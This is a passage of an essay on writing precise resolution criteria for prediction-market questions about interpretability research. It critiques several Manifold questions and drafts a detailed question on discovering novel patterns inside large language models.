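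These rulings make sense because Gao wanted to find out whether people considered this a good research direction. Another commenter thought that such research could be worthwhile even if nobody fully understood a model by 2028, for instance because it might reveal how models organise their activations. Gao replied that a forecasting question needs a clear line somewhere, and encouraged the commenter to write a separate one. The price therefore doesn't measure whether the research is worthwhile.

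A question's title can also fail to match its criteria. Manifold's *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?* rules out partial answers and settles only when researchers broadly agree that the problem is solved. A casual reader would take its price, which was 33%, to mean that researchers understood a third of GPT-2. The description is also inconsistent, first requiring researchers to understand the majority of GPT-2's computations and a few lines later all of them. The question has no deadline by which a lack of consensus would produce a NO. A commenter noticed the mismatch with the title and suggested cancelling the question.

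Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023) was much easier to settle. Nanda had published the 200 problems in December 2022, with a table showing which ones had "existing work". Twelve did when the question opened in July 2023, and the answer was to be the share that did at the start of 2025. At one point Manifold's price was 23%. The final count was 29 problems, or 14.5%, in the online document the creator had chosen as the main source, and 28 in his backup spreadsheet. He settled the question at 14%.

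A difference of one problem hardly matters. More importantly, a problem with existing work isn't necessarily solved, since somebody may have tried it and failed. The count also depends on whether anyone kept the table up to date. Although the question's title said "solved", it measured fairly precisely how many entries had been filled in.

A prediction can also have a date but no criteria for settling it. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, the host says Eric Ho, the head of Goodfire, predicts we will fully decode neural networks by 2028. Ho suggests measuring progress by how much of a network researchers can reconstruct from the concepts they extract. That would be easy to measure, but the partly random SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues did nearly as well on this measure as ordinary ones, so a high percentage would be weak evidence that anyone understood the network.

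### What a question on novelty has to specify

A question about whether a pattern is new can fail in all of these ways, so its author should decide at least nine things before anyone trades on it.

1. **Eligible models.** In Manifold's *By what date will at least one SOTA reasoning model use neuralese?*, which is about models that reason in activations instead of words, only the three to five best models count. They must also be in public use or doing real work inside a company. The second condition is sensible for a question on novelty, because it excludes networks that somebody built only to exhibit a pattern. The first would exclude most of the small open models that interpretability researchers study.

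2. **Unit of discovery.** If only single features counted, the question would exclude most mechanisms. It would also exclude the curves that Bhalla and colleagues found for days and temperatures, which an SAE tends to spread over many features. It is safer to allow groups of directions, curved shapes and mechanisms as well, provided that the finders publish a description of the whole pattern.

3. **Evidence of a causal role.** A successful intervention isn't enough, because partly random SAEs edited outputs as well as ordinary ones did. The question should require a comparison with random changes of the same size. As in Casper's fixed list of edits, the researchers should also state their predictions before they run the test.

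4. **Usefulness.** The author has to say whether the pattern must be useful to the model or to people. If it only has to be useful to the model, the baseline can be the damage from disabling random patterns of the same size. If it has to be useful to people, the question should name the task and the rival methods, and say whether those methods may use labelled data. Marks, for example, thinks interpretability is most promising where nobody has data that isolates the unwanted behaviour, which is exactly where ordinary probes are at a disadvantage.

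5. **Reference inventory and cutoff date.** These must say which fields count and whether one obscure publication is enough. Experts can easily be unaware of older work. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a researcher describes how Claude found a paper from 2010 and turned its algorithm into part of an SAE. The researcher had never heard of the algorithm, although it came from the very field that SAEs belong to. It improved the results by a few percentage points on artificial data.

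6. **New combinations.** Almost every pattern has old parts, so the author must say when their arrangement counts as new. One workable rule is that the arrangement must predict something that the parts don't predict separately. In the addition mechanism, for example, the estimate of size could slip while the last digit stayed right, so the model should sometimes be wrong by exactly ten. Neither path predicts this by itself.

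7. **Judges and ties.** A panel should be more reliable than one person. If each judge were right 70% of the time and their mistakes were independent, a majority of five would be right 84% of the time. Real judges who have read the same textbooks will share some mistakes, so a panel should include people from several fields. The rules also need to cover a judge who drops out and leaves an even number.

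8. **Deadline.** "By 2025" meant before 1 January 2025 in the question about open problems, but many people would read it as the end of the year. The author should give the full date and say whether it applies to the discovery, its publication or its confirmation. A result from 30 December can hardly have been repeated by anyone else on the 31st.

9. **Discoveries made by AI.** AI systems now do some interpretability research by themselves, so the question should say whether their findings count. A trader on Manifold, possibly Yudkowsky, wrote that it doesn't matter whether people can understand the program that makes the discovery, as long as they can understand what it found. That seems the right rule, but it needs a test of whether people really do understand it.

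### A draft

A complete question might then read as follows.

**Will anyone publish, by 31 December 2028, a pattern inside a large language model that no publication described before 2007?**

1. The model must have at least one billion parameters and have learned mainly from general text. People must have been using it for something other than testing before the discovery. Models that someone trained in order to produce the pattern don't count.

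2. The pattern may be a direction, a group of directions, a curve or surface, or a mechanism. The finders must describe it in at most 300 words and give examples. Patterns that only stand for particular people, products, places or events don't count.

3. The finders must publish their predictions before testing them on new inputs. Changing the pattern must have the predicted effect at least 20 percentage points more often than the best of 100 random changes of the same size. A second team with no members in common must repeat the result, on the same model or another eligible one.

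4. Disabling the pattern must make the model worse at an ability that the finders named in advance. The damage must be greater than from disabling any of 100 random patterns of the same size. People don't need to have a use for the pattern.

5. The pattern is old if a publication from before 1 January 2007 describes it, in any field or language, however few people read it. A new arrangement of old parts counts as new if no such publication describes the arrangement and it predicts behaviour that the parts don't predict separately.

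6. Twenty people read the finders' description, and twenty others read the closest earlier one. Working without AI, both groups predict the model's behaviour on 50 new inputs chosen by the second team. The first group's average must be at least 10 percentage points higher.

7. Discoveries by AI systems count on the same terms.

8. Five judges decide whether the pattern meets condition 5: two psychologists, two computer scientists and a linguist. They may not trade on the question, have taken part in the discovery or work for the company that built the model. Anyone may send them earlier publications for 60 days, and they must check each one themselves. They publish their votes and reasons. The majority decides, and a tie means NO.

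9. The finders must publish between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028. The tests in conditions 3 and 6 may finish as late as 30 June 2029, and the judges must rule by 31 October 2029. Later evidence doesn't change the ruling. If nobody can assemble a panel, the question is cancelled and traders get their stakes back.

Some of the numbers are arbitrary, and another author might reasonably choose 15 percentage points instead of 20. Fixing them in advance matters more than their exact values. The sixth condition, the most unusual, tests both whether people understand the description and whether it adds anything to the older one. If both groups did equally well, the researchers would probably have given an old idea a new name.

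The draft leaves out Yudkowsky's paragraph on intent, so a pattern doesn't have to explain an ability that older AI lacked. Adding that requirement would make a YES more impressive, but judges would have to decide what "explain" means for something as broad as conversation. An author who cares mainly about explaining new abilities could ask a separate question about one of them, such as inventing jokes that people find funny.

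### Three candidates under different wordings

To see how much depends on these choices, suppose that two other authors each write a one-sentence version.

- **Strict:** a pattern in a large language model, none of whose parts appeared in any publication before 2007, that explains an ability no AI had then.
- **Loose:** a pattern in any neural network that differs in at least one detail from everything AI and cognitive science had described by 2006.

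The last column of the table applies the draft, ignoring its dates because researchers published all three candidates before 2027.

| Candidate | Strict | Loose | Draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's plan of provoking a pawn move before a queen sacrifice | NO: AlphaZero isn't a language model | YES: the exact plan is probably missing from both fields, and chess books don't count | NO: AlphaZero isn't a language model |
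| Adding numbers by combining a rough estimate with the last digit | NO: the parts are old, and computers could already add | YES: nobody in either field seems to have described this arrangement | Possibly YES, if it passes the tests |
| The workspace in Claude | NO: Baars described the organisation in 1988 | YES: silent reasoning uses the directions that prepare the model to speak | Probably NO, but it depends on the description |

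Every answer changes between the strict and the loose wording, although the evidence is the same in both columns. Two forecasters who agreed completely about what researchers had found could therefore give probabilities near 0% and 100%, only because they read different versions of the question.

The workspace is the hardest case for the draft. The judges would almost immediately reject a submission described as "a shared store that many processes can read". If the finders submitted only the link between silent reasoning and speech, the judges would have to compare it with older ideas about inner speech, and the result would be less certain. Finders who want a YES therefore have a reason to describe their pattern as narrowly as possible. The reading test only partly prevents this, by requiring that the extra detail help people predict what the model does.

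### Precise criteria or expert judgement

Precise criteria protect forecasters from a judge's arbitrary decisions, but they can produce a clear answer to the wrong question, as the count of existing work did. Criteria can also seem precise when two people could follow them exactly and still disagree about the answer. Manifold's *Do Anthropic's training updates make SAE features as interpretable?* names the eligible models, links to a complete testing method and requires a statistically significant result at p = 0.1. However, a significance test normally checks for a difference, while the title is about whether the features are equally interpretable. A significant result could mean that the new features were worse, and a small study could easily miss a real difference.

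Questions with numerical answers can also require judgement. Manifold's *What is the largest annual revenue a single company will get* concerns revenue from mechanistic interpretability in 2028, measured in 2022 dollars. A company that used interpretability to debug a chatbot would have no separate figure for the resulting revenue, so the creator promises a best estimate, including for unclear cases.

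At the other extreme, Manifold's question *Is superposition true?* was to be settled by a poll. Its listed signs of a YES include researchers often using the assumption successfully to understand models like GPT, and its signs of a NO include interpretable features that aren't linear. Both could easily be true at once, since SAEs have helped find some concepts while others seem to form curves. Forecasters would have to guess who would vote and how those voters would weigh the conflicting signs.

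Deciding whether a finding is new unavoidably takes some judgement, so under the draft, the panel only compares the finding with earlier knowledge. Judges aren't needed to decide whether an intervention worked or whether a result met the deadline.

Forecasters would still have to predict that comparison, and experts often disagree about novelty. The panel could make this easier by publishing rulings on a few existing candidates, such as the addition mechanism, the workspace and the hypothesis about "and", before the question opened. These would show how finely the judges compare ideas, which Yudkowsky's exclusions and replies don't make clear. The judges might get one of these rulings wrong and then feel bound by it, but forecasters would at least know about the mistake in advance.

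Splitting the question in two would also help. The first part would be whether any candidate passes the experimental tests, and the second whether the judges call a passing candidate new. If no candidate passed, traders would get back their stakes in the second part. Separate prices would show whether traders doubted the research or expected the judges to recognise an old idea, which the single price of Yudkowsky's question does not show.

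Finally, a question on novelty could pay out according to the percentage of judges who call the pattern new, rather than resolving to yes or no. The question about open problems also paid out according to a percentage. If three of the five judges called a pattern new, YES shares would pay 60% of their full value. The price would then be a forecast of how many judges would be convinced, and a narrow vote would no longer have the same effect as a unanimous one.
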